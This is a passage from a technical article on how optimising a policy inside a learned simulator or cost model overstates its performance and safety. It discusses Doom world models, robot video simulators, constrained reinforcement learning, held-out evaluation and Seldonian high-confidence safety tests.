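| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

(Survival time is a reward, so the gap here is the score in the model minus the real score.)

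At the lowest temperature, the controller survived almost the entire game in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which averaged 210. With so little randomness, the model never produced the outcome in which a monster fires, so the controller had no fireballs to dodge. In early experiments, the controller also exploited subtler errors in the model. In some games it moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting, and when a fireball did begin to form, it moved in ways that made the fireball disappear. The controller had access to the model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing inside the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

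Raising the temperature made the model's errors harder to exploit reliably and the simulated game harder to play. At 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model. At 1.30, the real score fell again because the simulated game had become too hard to learn from. Raising the temperature works as a remedy only if someone can test the controllers outside the model. An engineer who had only the model scores would have picked the controller trained at 0.10, which scored lowest of the five in the real game.

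### Where video simulators go wrong

Recent work in robotics uses much larger models that generate the camera images a robot would see after each movement. The policies are often *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn images and a written instruction into movements. Many studies test them on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO runs on an ordinary physics simulator, which these studies use in place of the real world.

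A generated video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of successful robot tasks and altered the actions, for example by making the gripper let go too early. They ran the altered actions to see which failed, then had published world models predict the outcomes. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model they tested rated 79 per cent of the 484 confirmed failures as likely successes and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. On another group, it rated almost everything as a failure, including 99.7 per cent of the real successes.

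Xu and colleagues suggest that a model can rate failures as successes when its training data show only one action in each situation, because it can fit the outcome without learning how a different action would have changed it. After more training on the original data, the share of failures rated as successes stayed at 80 per cent. Training on altered actions with confirmed outcomes reduced it to between 30 and 43 per cent in four separate runs. In the run they report in most detail, the share of real successes rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. These tests used fixed sequences of actions, so they show errors that policy training could exploit but do not measure how far it would exploit them.

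Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied where such errors occur, using "hallucination" to mean simulated video that stays plausible while departing from what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that hallucinations cluster in situations with little training data, especially at the edges of what the recordings cover. Sometimes the model redraws an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. In other cases, its predictions hardly depend on the action, or a long simulation drifts into impossible events, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

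Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signs that can be computed without real outcomes. One is how much the prediction varies when the model repeats it with different random noise. Each sign's correlation with the actual prediction error was about 0.80 in absolute value, over about 9,000 held-out recordings. But the recordings came from the same tasks as the training data, and no policy had been optimized to exploit errors that the signs miss. They also caution that their results may not hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots.

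They conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage. The results of Xu and colleagues support this, but show that the kind of data also matters. With equal numbers of failures per task, a model trained on failures from deliberately altered actions separated success from failure far better than one trained on fresh failures from the robot's own policy. The average difference between the model's ratings of successes and failures was 0.124 with altered actions and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. Collecting more data from the policy may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

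### Robot policies trained in learned video

Measuring the gap requires scoring the same trained policy twice, once inside the model it was trained in and once outside it. Many studies report only the outside score because they are designed to show that the training improved the robot.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, are an example. They try to keep false successes from misleading the policy. Before training it, they replay recorded actions in the simulator and compare the generated images with the recorded ones, using measures such as depth and motion. A separate network learns from these comparisons to give each stretch of eight generated images a hallucination score H, from 0 for faithful to 1 for badly wrong. During training, a reward R then counts only as

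(1 − αH) × R.

With α = 0.3, a simulated success with a score of 0.5 earns 85 per cent of the normal reward. (Related methods charge the policy a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.) After 200 training steps in a simulator that stayed fixed, the success rates in LIBERO were as follows:

| Policy | Spatial tasks | Goal tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in the simulator | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
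| Trained without hallucination scores | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| Trained with hallucination scores | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Training in the simulator clearly helped, and most of the improvement came without the hallucination scores. Adding the scores raised success by eight points on the Spatial tasks and lowered it by 2.4 on the Goal tasks, where a stronger setting of α = 1 raised it to 66.2 per cent. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts before training, in 29 after training with the method from *WoVR*, and in 32 with hallucination scores. The difference between 29 and 32 could easily be chance.

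Chen and colleagues report no success rate inside the simulator, so we cannot tell from their results how accurately it estimated real success. The policy may have exploited the simulator in one of their comparisons. Without hallucination scores, its real success rate on the Object tasks rose to 54.2 per cent after 120 training steps, then fell to 49.6 per cent after 200. Exploitation could explain the fall, but so could ordinary variation between evaluations. The evidence would be much stronger if the simulated success rate had kept rising while the real one fell.

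Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) report both scores in *PrimeSim*. They built a video simulator from 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations and trained a policy in it for 200 steps without using LIBERO. Success in LIBERO rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent, while the simulator's estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 per cent. The simulator therefore overstated the failure rate by 1.6 points before training and by 1.3 points afterwards.

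Comparing scores from before and after training separates the existing error from the error that training added. Here the gap moved by 0.3 points in the direction that the optimizer's curse predicts, which is far too little to distinguish from noise. A success rate of 73 per cent over 300 attempts has a standard error of about 2.6 points. So any exploitation in this experiment was small. The result covers one policy and one deliberately short training run, with a physics simulator in place of a real robot. Davies and colleagues describe the use of their simulator on physical robots as still open.

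*Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports a small gap. Its method uses a learned model to choose actions by looking a short way ahead. On a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing itself upright, the trained policy's predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the predictions cover only a short horizon and the method replans from the real situation after every step. Neither reason applies to an own-model estimate for a whole warehouse shift, where the simulator has to continue from its own predictions until the end.

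### Checks on policies trained elsewhere

Several other studies compare success inside and outside a simulator, but for policies that were not optimised in it. *DreamTrue* (2026) uses recorded actions from four policies, *PlayWorld* (2026) uses a varied set of policies on real robots, and *WoVR+* (2026) uses two policies on each of three real tasks, before any reinforcement learning. Davies and colleagues used eight fixed policies and also tested a simpler video simulator for comparison.

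| Simulator | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | 8 policies in LIBERO, 300 attempts each | average error 2.8 points, largest 7.0 |
| Simpler simulator in the same study | the same 8 policies | average error 8.3 points, up to 18.3 for the strongest policies |
| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty in a physics simulator | average error 7.1 points (12.9 for an earlier model) |
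| *WoVR+* | 6 pairs of task and policy, 120 real attempts each | correlation 0.97 |
| *PlayWorld* | varied policies, 20 real attempts each | correlation 0.88 |

A high correlation means that the simulator tends to rank the policies correctly, but the correlation would stay the same if ten points were added to every estimate. The earlier model in the *DreamTrue* comparison has an error of this kind. Its generated video sometimes shows a completed task after a failed grasp, so the line fitted to its results puts the success rate of a policy that always fails at 8.7 per cent. By contrast, the simpler simulator that Davies and colleagues tested underrated the best policies.

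Even when a simulator's errors on fixed policies are small, choosing the policy that scores best in it can overstate that policy's success. If the 2.8-point average error came from independent normal errors centred on zero, their standard deviation would be about 3.5 points. The simulator would then overstate the success of the best-scoring of ten equally good policies by about 5 points on average, several times the error that Davies and colleagues found after training. Their trained policy was a modified version of their starting policy, so the simulator probably made similar errors on both.

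The distance between the policy and the data probably also explains much of the contrast with Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber fitted their model to random play, then trained a controller to survive as long as possible, which took it far from anything in the recordings. Davies and colleagues started from a policy that already imitated successful demonstrations and trained it for only 200 more steps. A warehouse operator who wants a routing policy very different from the old one therefore cannot assume the gap will be only one or two points.

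## What does the bias do to a safety constraint?

The safest warehouse robot is one that never moves, so operators seldom minimise cost alone. They want as many deliveries per shift as possible from robots whose expected cost stays within the budget. Write R(π) for the expected number of deliveries, which is the *reward*, and b for the budget of four points. If the engineers compute both quantities in the training model, they solve

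maximise R̂(π) subject to Ĵ(π) ≤ b.

This search favours policies whose cost the model underestimates, even though it does not minimise the estimated cost. Those policies pass the budget test more easily. Maximising reward then leads the search to policies whose estimated cost is close to the limit, where small errors determine which ones pass.

### How an unsafe policy passes

Suppose the cost budget is 4, one policy has a true cost of 3 and another a true cost of 5, and the model's errors in estimating cost are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The safe policy's estimated cost is within the budget with a probability of 84 per cent, and the unsafe policy's with a probability of 16 per cent. When the unsafe policy passes, the model has underestimated its cost by 1.5 on average, compared with 0.3 when the safe policy passes. Unsafe policies are often also more productive, because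 robots that brake late and drive close to each other deliver more. A search for the most deliveries therefore tends to select policies that passed by mistake.

In the example of the ten routes, each route has a true crash probability of 0.2. If the safety constraint allows at most 0.1, every route violates it, but 98 per cent of the time at least one has a clean record and passes. On average, 3.3 of the ten pass, and the engineers can pick the quickest of these without looking at the crash estimates again.

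*Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) describes the same problem for any constraint estimated by a sample average. The solution tends to lie on the boundary of the estimated constraint, so it has a significant probability of violating the true one. On the boundary, even a slight underestimate of the cost means a violation.

### Reward minus λ times cost

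The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. For a multiplier λ of zero or more, the *Lagrangian* is

R̂(π) − λ(Ĵ(π) − b).

The multiplier is a price, here in deliveries per cost point. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, describe how training adjusts it: λ rises while the policy's estimated cost is over the budget and falls otherwise. For any given λ, the policy simply maximises R̂ − λĴ. Writing e_R and e_J for the model's errors in reward and cost,

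R̂ − λĴ = (R − λJ) + (e_R − λe_J).

When λ is above zero, the search favours policies whose cost is underestimated (negative e_J). This happens when the constraint *binds*, meaning that the budget holds the reward down. If the budget is tight enough to prevent many deliveries, λ is high and the search selects almost entirely on cost errors. If the most productive policy easily meets the budget, the constraint is *slack*, λ is zero, and cost errors don't affect the search.

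For M equally good policies with normal errors, the chosen policy's cost is too low on average by

k(λσ_J² − ρσ_Rσ_J) / √(σ_R² + λ²σ_J² − 2ρλσ_Rσ_J).

Here σ_R and σ_J are the standard deviations of the two errors, ρ is the correlation between them, and k is the average maximum of M standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten policies. The formula treats λ as fixed, though in training it also depends on the data. With both standard deviations equal to one, ten policies give these average underestimates of cost:

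| λ | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Errors that tend to flatter both reward and cost (ρ = −0.5) | Errors that tend to flatter one and penalise the other (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (slack) | 0 | 0.77 | −0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.49 |

A learned simulator's errors in deliveries and cost are unlikely to be independent, because the same predictions about what happens next determine both. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies this case. The reward and cost of each step are known, and all the error comes from a single estimated table of transition probabilities. If the simulator fails to predict that robots collide when they pass half a metre apart, it leaves out both the penalty and the deliveries lost while staff clear the aisle. A search for reward alone would exploit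 that flaw, so the cost estimate can be biased even when the constraint is slack. Other errors partly cancel. For example, a simulator that exaggerates how fast robots accelerate may predict too many deliveries and also too many emergency stops.

The multiplier can also help reduce the bias, because it is a single number and so is hard to overfit. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on one set of data and set the multipliers on another, which made their bound on the constraint violation independent of the classifier's complexity. In their simulated task, the classifiers came closer to meeting the constraint on new data but were slightly less accurate. Unlike a classifier, however, a robot's policy changes the data it will encounter.

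### The same effect in engineering design

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured the effect of selecting designs through a learned constraint in three design problems. In each, an optimiser looks for the cheapest design that satisfies a fitted model of a safety or production requirement, and a detailed simulation then checks whether that design meets the true requirement. They also tried adding a safety margin large enough to cover the fitted model's error at about 90 per cent of randomly drawn designs.

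| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin worked as intended for random designs but gave almost no protection for the designs that the optimiser chose. Thind and colleagues had fitted the models to overestimate the constrained quantity at most training points, so a general tendency to underestimate it doesn't explain this result.

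Another test on the reactor and the chemical plant compared the chosen designs with random designs that were equally close to the boundary. In almost every run, the margin covered the chosen designs less often, by 12 to 70 percentage points. So most of the loss came from the optimiser's choice, not from being near the boundary alone. Adding a penalty that pulled the optimiser away from the boundary raised coverage to 100 per cent in 28 of 30 runs. This fits the Lagrangian account, although the penalty pulled every design towards one fixed, safe point, where the fitted model may have been accurate anyway.

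### An exact result for convex problems

For one class of problems, mathematicians can say exactly how much selection through a constraint matters. Suppose the engineers set only two numbers, the robots' top speed and their following distance. They take N recorded encounters, called *scenarios*, and choose the most productive setting that avoids a collision in all of them. The chosen setting has a perfect record by construction. If the problem is convex and has d decision variables, the average probability that the setting fails in a new encounter is at most

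d/(N + 1).

With two variables and 199 encounters, this is 1 per cent.

A counting argument bounds the chance that a setting chosen on N encounters fails in a new one. If one of N + 1 encounters is hidden at random, the setting chosen on the other N can fail in the hidden encounter only if including it would have changed the choice. An encounter whose removal changes the solution is a *support constraint*, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. The chance that the hidden encounter is a support constraint, and therefore the chance of failure, is at most d/(N + 1). *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation* (Calafiore, 2009) gives the exact average chance of failure as the expected number of support constraints divided by N + 1.

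Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the whole distribution, from which the average follows by integration. The probability that the chosen solution's failure rate V exceeds ε satisfies

P(V > ε) ≤ the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios from N. The two sides are equal if the problem always has exactly d support constraints, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. With ten variables, 2,942 scenarios are enough to keep the failure rate at or below 1 per cent, except with a probability of one in 100,000.

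The result holds for any distribution of scenarios, but it has conditions:

- The scenarios are independent draws from the distribution that the solution will face.
- Each scenario allows a closed, convex set of solutions, so any mixture of two allowed solutions is also allowed. The objective is linear, or one can rewrite it as linear.
- The sampled problem has a feasible region with a non-empty interior and a unique solution. (A tie-breaking rule can replace uniqueness.)

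A neural policy breaks the convexity condition. One network may steer left round a pedestrian and another right, and a network with the average of their weights may drive straight ahead. A neural policy also has too many variables for the bound to be useful. With a million weights and 10,000 recorded shifts, d/(N + 1) is about 100, but a probability can't exceed 1. If the scenarios come from the learned simulator, even a valid bound would only limit failures in the simulator. The result also limits how often a scenario's constraint fails, whereas the warehouse budget limits an expected cost.

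Convexity matters only because it caps the number of support constraints, as *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out. The guarantee would still hold if that number were capped in another way. But *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) constructs a non-convex problem in which every sampled constraint is a support constraint, however many there are. Finding the smallest set of scenarios that determines the solution may also be a very hard combinatorial problem, according to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026). Any larger set that determines the solution also gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one.

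### COptiDICE and its successors

*Offline constrained reinforcement learning* tries to learn a high-reward policy within a cost budget from logged data alone. Lee and colleagues tested the plain approach, which optimizes a policy and checks its cost in the same learned model. They used 10,000 small, randomly generated problems with a cost limit of 0.1. For each problem, they fitted a model to between 10 and 2,000 logged episodes, solved the constrained problem exactly in that model, and computed the policy's true cost. With few episodes, the policies violated the limit severely. The researchers attribute this to the solver exploiting the situations and actions that the data left most uncertain.

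COptiDICE estimates a policy's cost without simulating it. It estimates how much more or less often each situation and action would occur under the new policy than in the logs, and reweights the logged costs accordingly. Because this estimate has errors too, COptiDICE constrains an upper bound on the cost. To compute the bound, it looks for the distribution of records that gives the policy the highest cost while staying within a set distance of the logged distribution and consistent with how situations follow one another. It then adjusts the multiplier λ according to this pessimistic cost. A larger permitted distance gives a more cautious policy.

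Lee and colleagues give a good reason to treat cost and reward differently. Errors in the reward may do little harm if the estimates still rank actions correctly, but a constraint compares the cost estimate itself with a fixed number. Keeping the new policy close to the logged one helped meet the cost limit when the logged policy's true cost was 0.09. When the logged policy's cost was 0.11, all the comparison methods violated the limit severely, while COptiDICE generally met it.

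COptiDICE did much worse on a larger benchmark. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the successor it proposes, CORSDICE, and several other methods on 38 simulated control and driving tasks. The costs are averages over five training runs, scaled so that the limit is 1.

| Method | Tasks over the limit | Highest cost on any task | Average reward |
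|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating only the safe logged episodes | 8 of 38 | 2.19 | 0.40 |
| BCQ-Lag, a standard offline method with a multiplier | 32 of 38 | 7.50 | 0.78 |
| COptiDICE | 25 of 38 | 6.00 | 0.56 |
| CORSDICE | 0 of 38 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

(The average rewards are also on the benchmark's normalised scale.) CORSDICE's record comes from a better cost estimate. One training shortcut improves methods of this family on problems without constraints, but the weights it produces reflect only how much more likely the new policy makes each action, not how much more likely it makes each situation. CORSDICE recovers the missing part in a separate step, which reduced the typical error on three tests of estimated reward from 88–112 points to 9–26. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of upper bounds, because Kim and colleagues describe COptiDICE with a constraint on the plain estimate.

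Two papers differ on how much errors in the cost estimate matter. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated future costs as a key cause of violations during training. Its method records unsafe situations and adds an extra cost near them, which significantly reduced violations while keeping performance comparable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) found that a worse learned cost estimate raised violations only slightly. But its method removes unsafe actions before optimising the reward, which may give the search fewer chances to exploit errors.

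None of these methods can learn about a danger that doesn't appear in the logs. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses logs that contain no violations by giving the learner a description of the constraint alongside the data.

### Tightening the budget

The simplest correction is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. With five trips per route this doesn't help, because a route with no recorded crashes has an estimated crash probability of zero and passes any budget. With 50 trips per route, a smaller budget lets fewer unsafe routes pass, but it also rejects more safe ones. The table shows the chance that at least one of the ten unsafe routes passes, and the chance that a single safe route with a true crash probability of 0.08 passes. The real budget is 0.1 throughout.

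| Budget used in training | At least one of ten unsafe routes passes | The safe route passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 39% | 79% |
| 0.08 | 17% | 63% |
| 0.06 | 5.5% | 43% |
| 0.04 | 1.3% | 23% |

Vaswani and colleagues bound the reward lost by tightening the budget in a general constrained problem with finitely many situations and actions. Suppose the engineers train with a budget of b − Δ. If the cost estimates for the final policy and the truly best policy are both within roughly Δ of their true values, the final policy meets the real budget, b. Tightening reduces reward by at most 2Δλ, on top of the ordinary estimation errors, where λ is the multiplier at the solution. One Δ comes from the smaller budget, and the other from the possibility that the model overstates the best policy's cost by Δ. If a cost point is worth three deliveries, tightening the budget from four points to three could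 reduce deliveries by up to six a shift.

A strict guarantee also needs more data than one that permits a small violation. The sample size grows by a factor of about

1/((1 − γ)²ζ²),

where γ is the discount factor and ζ is how far the safest policy's cost lies below the budget. With γ = 0.99 and a safest policy ten points below the budget, the factor is 100. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes that the engineers can draw the same number of samples for every situation and action, and logged data don't offer that.

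The margin has to cover the error of the policy the search selects, which is usually larger than a typical policy's error. Thind and colleagues enlarged their margin to cover 99 per cent of random designs instead of 90. For one type of fitted model, the larger margin protected the chosen designs, but the objective values of those designs were 20 to 26 per cent worse. For neural networks, coverage still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

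Cautious bounds similarly reduce reward. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of costs to limit the probability of a violation to 2 per cent. In 82 of 90 training runs, the final violation probability was below that limit, usually far below it, with some loss of reward.

A margin sacrifices less performance if it is large only where the model is wrong. Thind and colleagues compared a constant margin with one that sacrificed the same amount of performance but was fitted mainly to the errors at designs the optimiser had chosen. Violation rates on the three problems were 26, 20 and 22 per cent with the constant margin, and 7, 8 and 10 per cent with the fitted one. To fit the margin, they had to check about 2,100 designs against the true requirement, which for a warehouse would mean trying risky policies on real robots.

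## How does splitting the data give a fairer estimate?

A warehouse operator can seldom test thousands of policies on real robots, but can easily hold back part of the logs from training and use it only to evaluate the finished policy. Training favours policies whose cost the training model underestimates. A second model, fitted to the held-back logs, has different random errors, so it is no more likely to underestimate the chosen policy's cost than any other policy's.

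### Two models from one set of logs

Mannor and colleagues describe the procedure for models with a finite number of situations and actions. In terms of costs, it has five steps:

1. Divide the logged data at random into a *calibration sample* and a *validation sample*.
2. From the calibration sample, estimate the cost of each action in each situation and the probabilities of what happens next. These estimates make up the training model.
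3. Find the policy with the lowest cost in the training model.
4. Estimate the same costs and probabilities again, from the validation sample alone. This gives the *evaluation model*, which plays no part in choosing the policy.
5. Compute the policy's cost in the evaluation model, and report this figure instead of the own-model estimate.

The fourth step needs a model because the held-out records come from the old policy. Nobody has run the new policy yet, so there are no results from shifts under it to average.

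Write π̂₁ for the policy that comes out of the third step and Ĵ₂ for costs computed in the evaluation model. Once the calibration sample is fixed, π̂₁ is fixed too. As far as the validation sample is concerned, someone might as well have written the policy down before collecting any data. If Ĵ₂ is unbiased for every policy fixed in advance, then

E[Ĵ₂(π̂₁)] = E[J(π̂₁)].

The argument fails for the own-model estimate because there the policy depends on the same records as the estimate.

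The argument holds only if the errors in the two samples are independent. If both models leave out pedestrians, for example, splitting the data does not remove that error. Splitting also does not remove the small bias that an evaluation model with estimated probabilities has for any fixed policy.

### The mail-order test

Mannor and colleagues used this procedure on the mail-order records to find the 6.3 per cent overstatement mentioned earlier. They fitted a model to 1 per cent of the records and optimised a mailing policy in it, then valued the policy in that model and in a second model fitted to the rest.

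The first value was almost always higher, by an average of about $2.12 in discounted profit per customer. The existing policy was worth $28.54 and the true optimum was $33.59, so the best policy would have added $5.05. The company would care about that gain when deciding whether to switch, and the overstatement was more than 40 per cent of it.

With 20 per cent of the records used for calibration and the same discount factor of 0.98, the average difference over 100 random splits was 1.6 per cent of the optimum. Across the seven discount factors tested, this average ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent.

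Splitting also makes ordinary confidence intervals usable. Mannor and colleagues derive a formula for the standard deviation of a fixed policy's estimated value, and warn that it does not hold for a policy optimised on the same data. They tested the formula on the company's existing policy, using many small portions of the records. At a discount factor of 0.98, the true value was within two standard deviations of the estimate 95.5 per cent of the time, almost exactly the expected rate. At 0.996, the rate fell to 92.2 per cent.

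### The chosen policy and the best policy

A held-out estimate is an unbiased estimate of the cost of the policy that training chose. It is generally too high as an estimate of the lowest cost that any policy could achieve, because training doesn't always find the best policy.

Of the ten routes in the earlier example, one has a crash probability of 0.1 and the other nine have 0.2. If the logs now contain ten trips along each route, the engineers can use all ten trips per route to choose a route, or use five to choose and the other five to evaluate the choice.

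| Use of the ten trips per route | Average true crash probability of the chosen route | Average reported crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and evaluate on all ten | 0.173 | 0.024 |
| Choose on five, evaluate on the other five | 0.182 | 0.182 |

Splitting the data makes the engineers' choice slightly worse. They find the safer route 18 per cent of the time with five trips, compared with 27 per cent with ten. But the reported figure is right on average for the route the robots will take. That average is still 0.082 above the crash probability of the best route.

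Van Hasselt proves that *cross-validation* has the same pessimistic bias. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, uses each part in turn for evaluation, and averages the results. On average, the estimate equals a weighted average of the options' true costs, weighted by the probability of choosing each one. This average can't be below the lowest true cost, and it equals the lowest only if the search never chooses an inferior option. When all ten routes are equally dangerous, no option is inferior, so cross-validation is unbiased, whereas the lowest estimate has one of its largest biases.

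No other method can be unbiased for the best achievable cost in every case, as earlier mathematicians proved for normal distributions and several others. In the route example, the average of any estimate based on a fixed number of trips is a polynomial in the true crash probabilities. A polynomial is smooth, but the lowest crash probability has a corner wherever two routes change places as the safest, so the two can't be equal for all crash probabilities.

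The pessimistic bias can be larger than the optimistic one it replaces. Van Hasselt fitted polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy data points and estimated the error of the best degree, which had a squared error of 4.34. The lowest estimate was off by 0.018 on average, while cross-validation that held out one point at a time overstated the error by 0.190.

Van Hasselt cites Mannor and colleagues for the claim that cross-validation is unbiased, and correctly says that it is biased as an estimate of the best achievable value. But Mannor and colleagues were estimating the value of the policy they had chosen, as an operator with a cost budget would, and their procedure works for that. The best achievable value matters for other decisions, such as whether to pay for more data.

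### How many clean trips are enough?

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in a single case. Suppose again that all ten routes have a crash probability of 0.2. The estimate from five held-out trips along the chosen route is 0.2 on average, but there is a 33 per cent chance that none of the five trips ends in a crash, which would make the estimate zero. This is much better than the own-model estimate, which was zero 98 per cent of the time, but it is not good enough for a safety decision.

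To show with 95 per cent confidence that the chosen route's crash probability is below 0.1, the operator needs 29 held-out trips without a crash. A route with a crash probability of exactly 0.1 would complete 28 trips without a crash 5.2 per cent of the time (0.9²⁸), and 29 trips 4.7 per cent of the time. A route with a crash probability of 0.2 would pass the 29-trip test less than once in 600 attempts.

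The test also rejects many good routes. One with a crash probability of 0.05, half the limit, has only a 23 per cent chance of completing 29 clean trips. A longer test can allow a few crashes at the same level of confidence, and it passes more of the safe routes:

| Held-out trips | Crashes allowed | Chance that a route with a crash probability of 0.05 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% |
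| 61 | 2 | 41% |

The operator has to pick the row before looking at the results, because extending the test after every crash gives an unsafe route several chances to pass.

### A safety test that can return no policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) builds such a test into the training procedure. In terms of costs, the user sets a ceiling and an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm uses one fifth of the logged episodes to choose one candidate policy, then uses the other four fifths to compute an upper confidence bound on that policy's cost. If the bound is below the ceiling, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

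The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra test is another chance of error. If it tested two unsafe policies on the same data and returned either one that passed, the error rate could be as high as 2δ. The chance of error also grows when engineers repeat the whole procedure. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, gives kδ as the upper bound on the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds.

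This design uses *importance weighting* instead of an evaluation model. This method estimates the new policy's cost from logged outcomes, giving more weight to outcomes that the new policy makes more likely.

The algorithm uses the training episodes to predict each policy's confidence bound on the held-out episodes, then looks for the best candidate among the policies predicted to pass the test. With few episodes, this prediction is too optimistic, so the candidate often fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting how far the candidate can differ from the old policy, and they choose the limit by cross-validation within the training data. If the limit is halfway between no change and no restriction, an action that the old policy takes 40 per cent of the time must keep a probability between 20 and 70 per cent.

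On Mountain Car, a standard test problem with an underpowered car in a valley, the strictest version of the algorithm found a safe improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with the limit. The researchers also used three problems to test an incremental version, which keeps collecting data and proposing policies. It accepted no bad policies on two of the problems, and on Mountain Car its error rate was below 0.6 per cent. The user had allowed an error rate of 5 per cent, so the tests were stricter than necessary on these problems.

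### Choosing the confidence bound

How strict the test is depends on the bound. For m independent costs between 0 and b, *Hoeffding's inequality* gives the upper bound

average cost + b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The Hoeffding bound holds for any distribution within that range, but it is very conservative. For 29 clean trips with δ = 0.05, it puts the crash probability below 0.23, while the exact calculation puts it below 0.1. Getting its upper limit down to 0.1 takes 150 clean trips.

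Student's t-test usually gives a tighter bound:

average cost + t × s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the recorded costs and t is a constant, about 1.7 for 20 records and δ = 0.05. The formula assumes that the average cost is roughly normally distributed, which is unrealistic when most of the cost comes from rare accidents. After five crash-free trips, s is zero and so is the upper bound. A route with a crash probability of 0.2 would therefore pass the test 33 per cent of the time, although the nominal error rate is 5 per cent.

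The warehouse budget has the same problem. Suppose a new policy averages one emergency stop per shift and has a collision, which costs 100 points, in one shift out of 25. Its expected cost is 5, which is over the budget of 4. In 20 trial shifts there is a 44 per cent chance of no collision at all. The t-test's upper bound on the cost would then be about 1.4 points, and the policy would pass. Hoeffding's inequality would prevent this, but if a shift can cost up to 200 points, even a policy with an average recorded cost of one point would need about 6,700 shifts to pass.

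Thomas and colleagues compared three methods of computing a bound, using data from a skewed distribution with occasional very large values, and found the t-test too cautious for small samples. It was too cautious because they were computing a lower bound on a reward; when the rare large values are costs, an upper bound is too optimistic instead. Their third method, the bootstrap, estimates the spread of the average by repeatedly resampling the records. Its error rate stayed close to the intended 5 per cent there, but if 20 recorded shifts contain no collision, the resamples can't contain one either.

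### What the guarantee covers

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to other kinds of machine learning. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For the warehouse, g would be the policy's true cost minus the budget. An algorithm that relies on an approximation such as the t-test is only "quasi-Seldonian".

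The test limits the probability that the procedure returns an unsafe policy, taken over all the data sets the algorithm might have received. The chance that a policy is unsafe given that it passed can be much higher. Suppose 100 warehouses run the procedure, and in 90 of them the search proposes a policy that is just over the budget and so is unsafe. At an error rate of 5 per cent, an average of 4.5 of these pass. If half of the ten safe policies also pass, nearly half of the approved policies are unsafe. An operator should therefore be less confident in a pass when the search usually proposes unsafe policies.

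The test can reject a policy but cannot improve it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a policy that someone else's algorithm has already trained. An operator could still run the safety test on a supplier's policy, as long as the supplier never had the held-out data.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses this two-part design, applying it to training with human feedback. One part of the data is used to select a candidate model, and the other to compute an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour.

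### Testing every candidate instead

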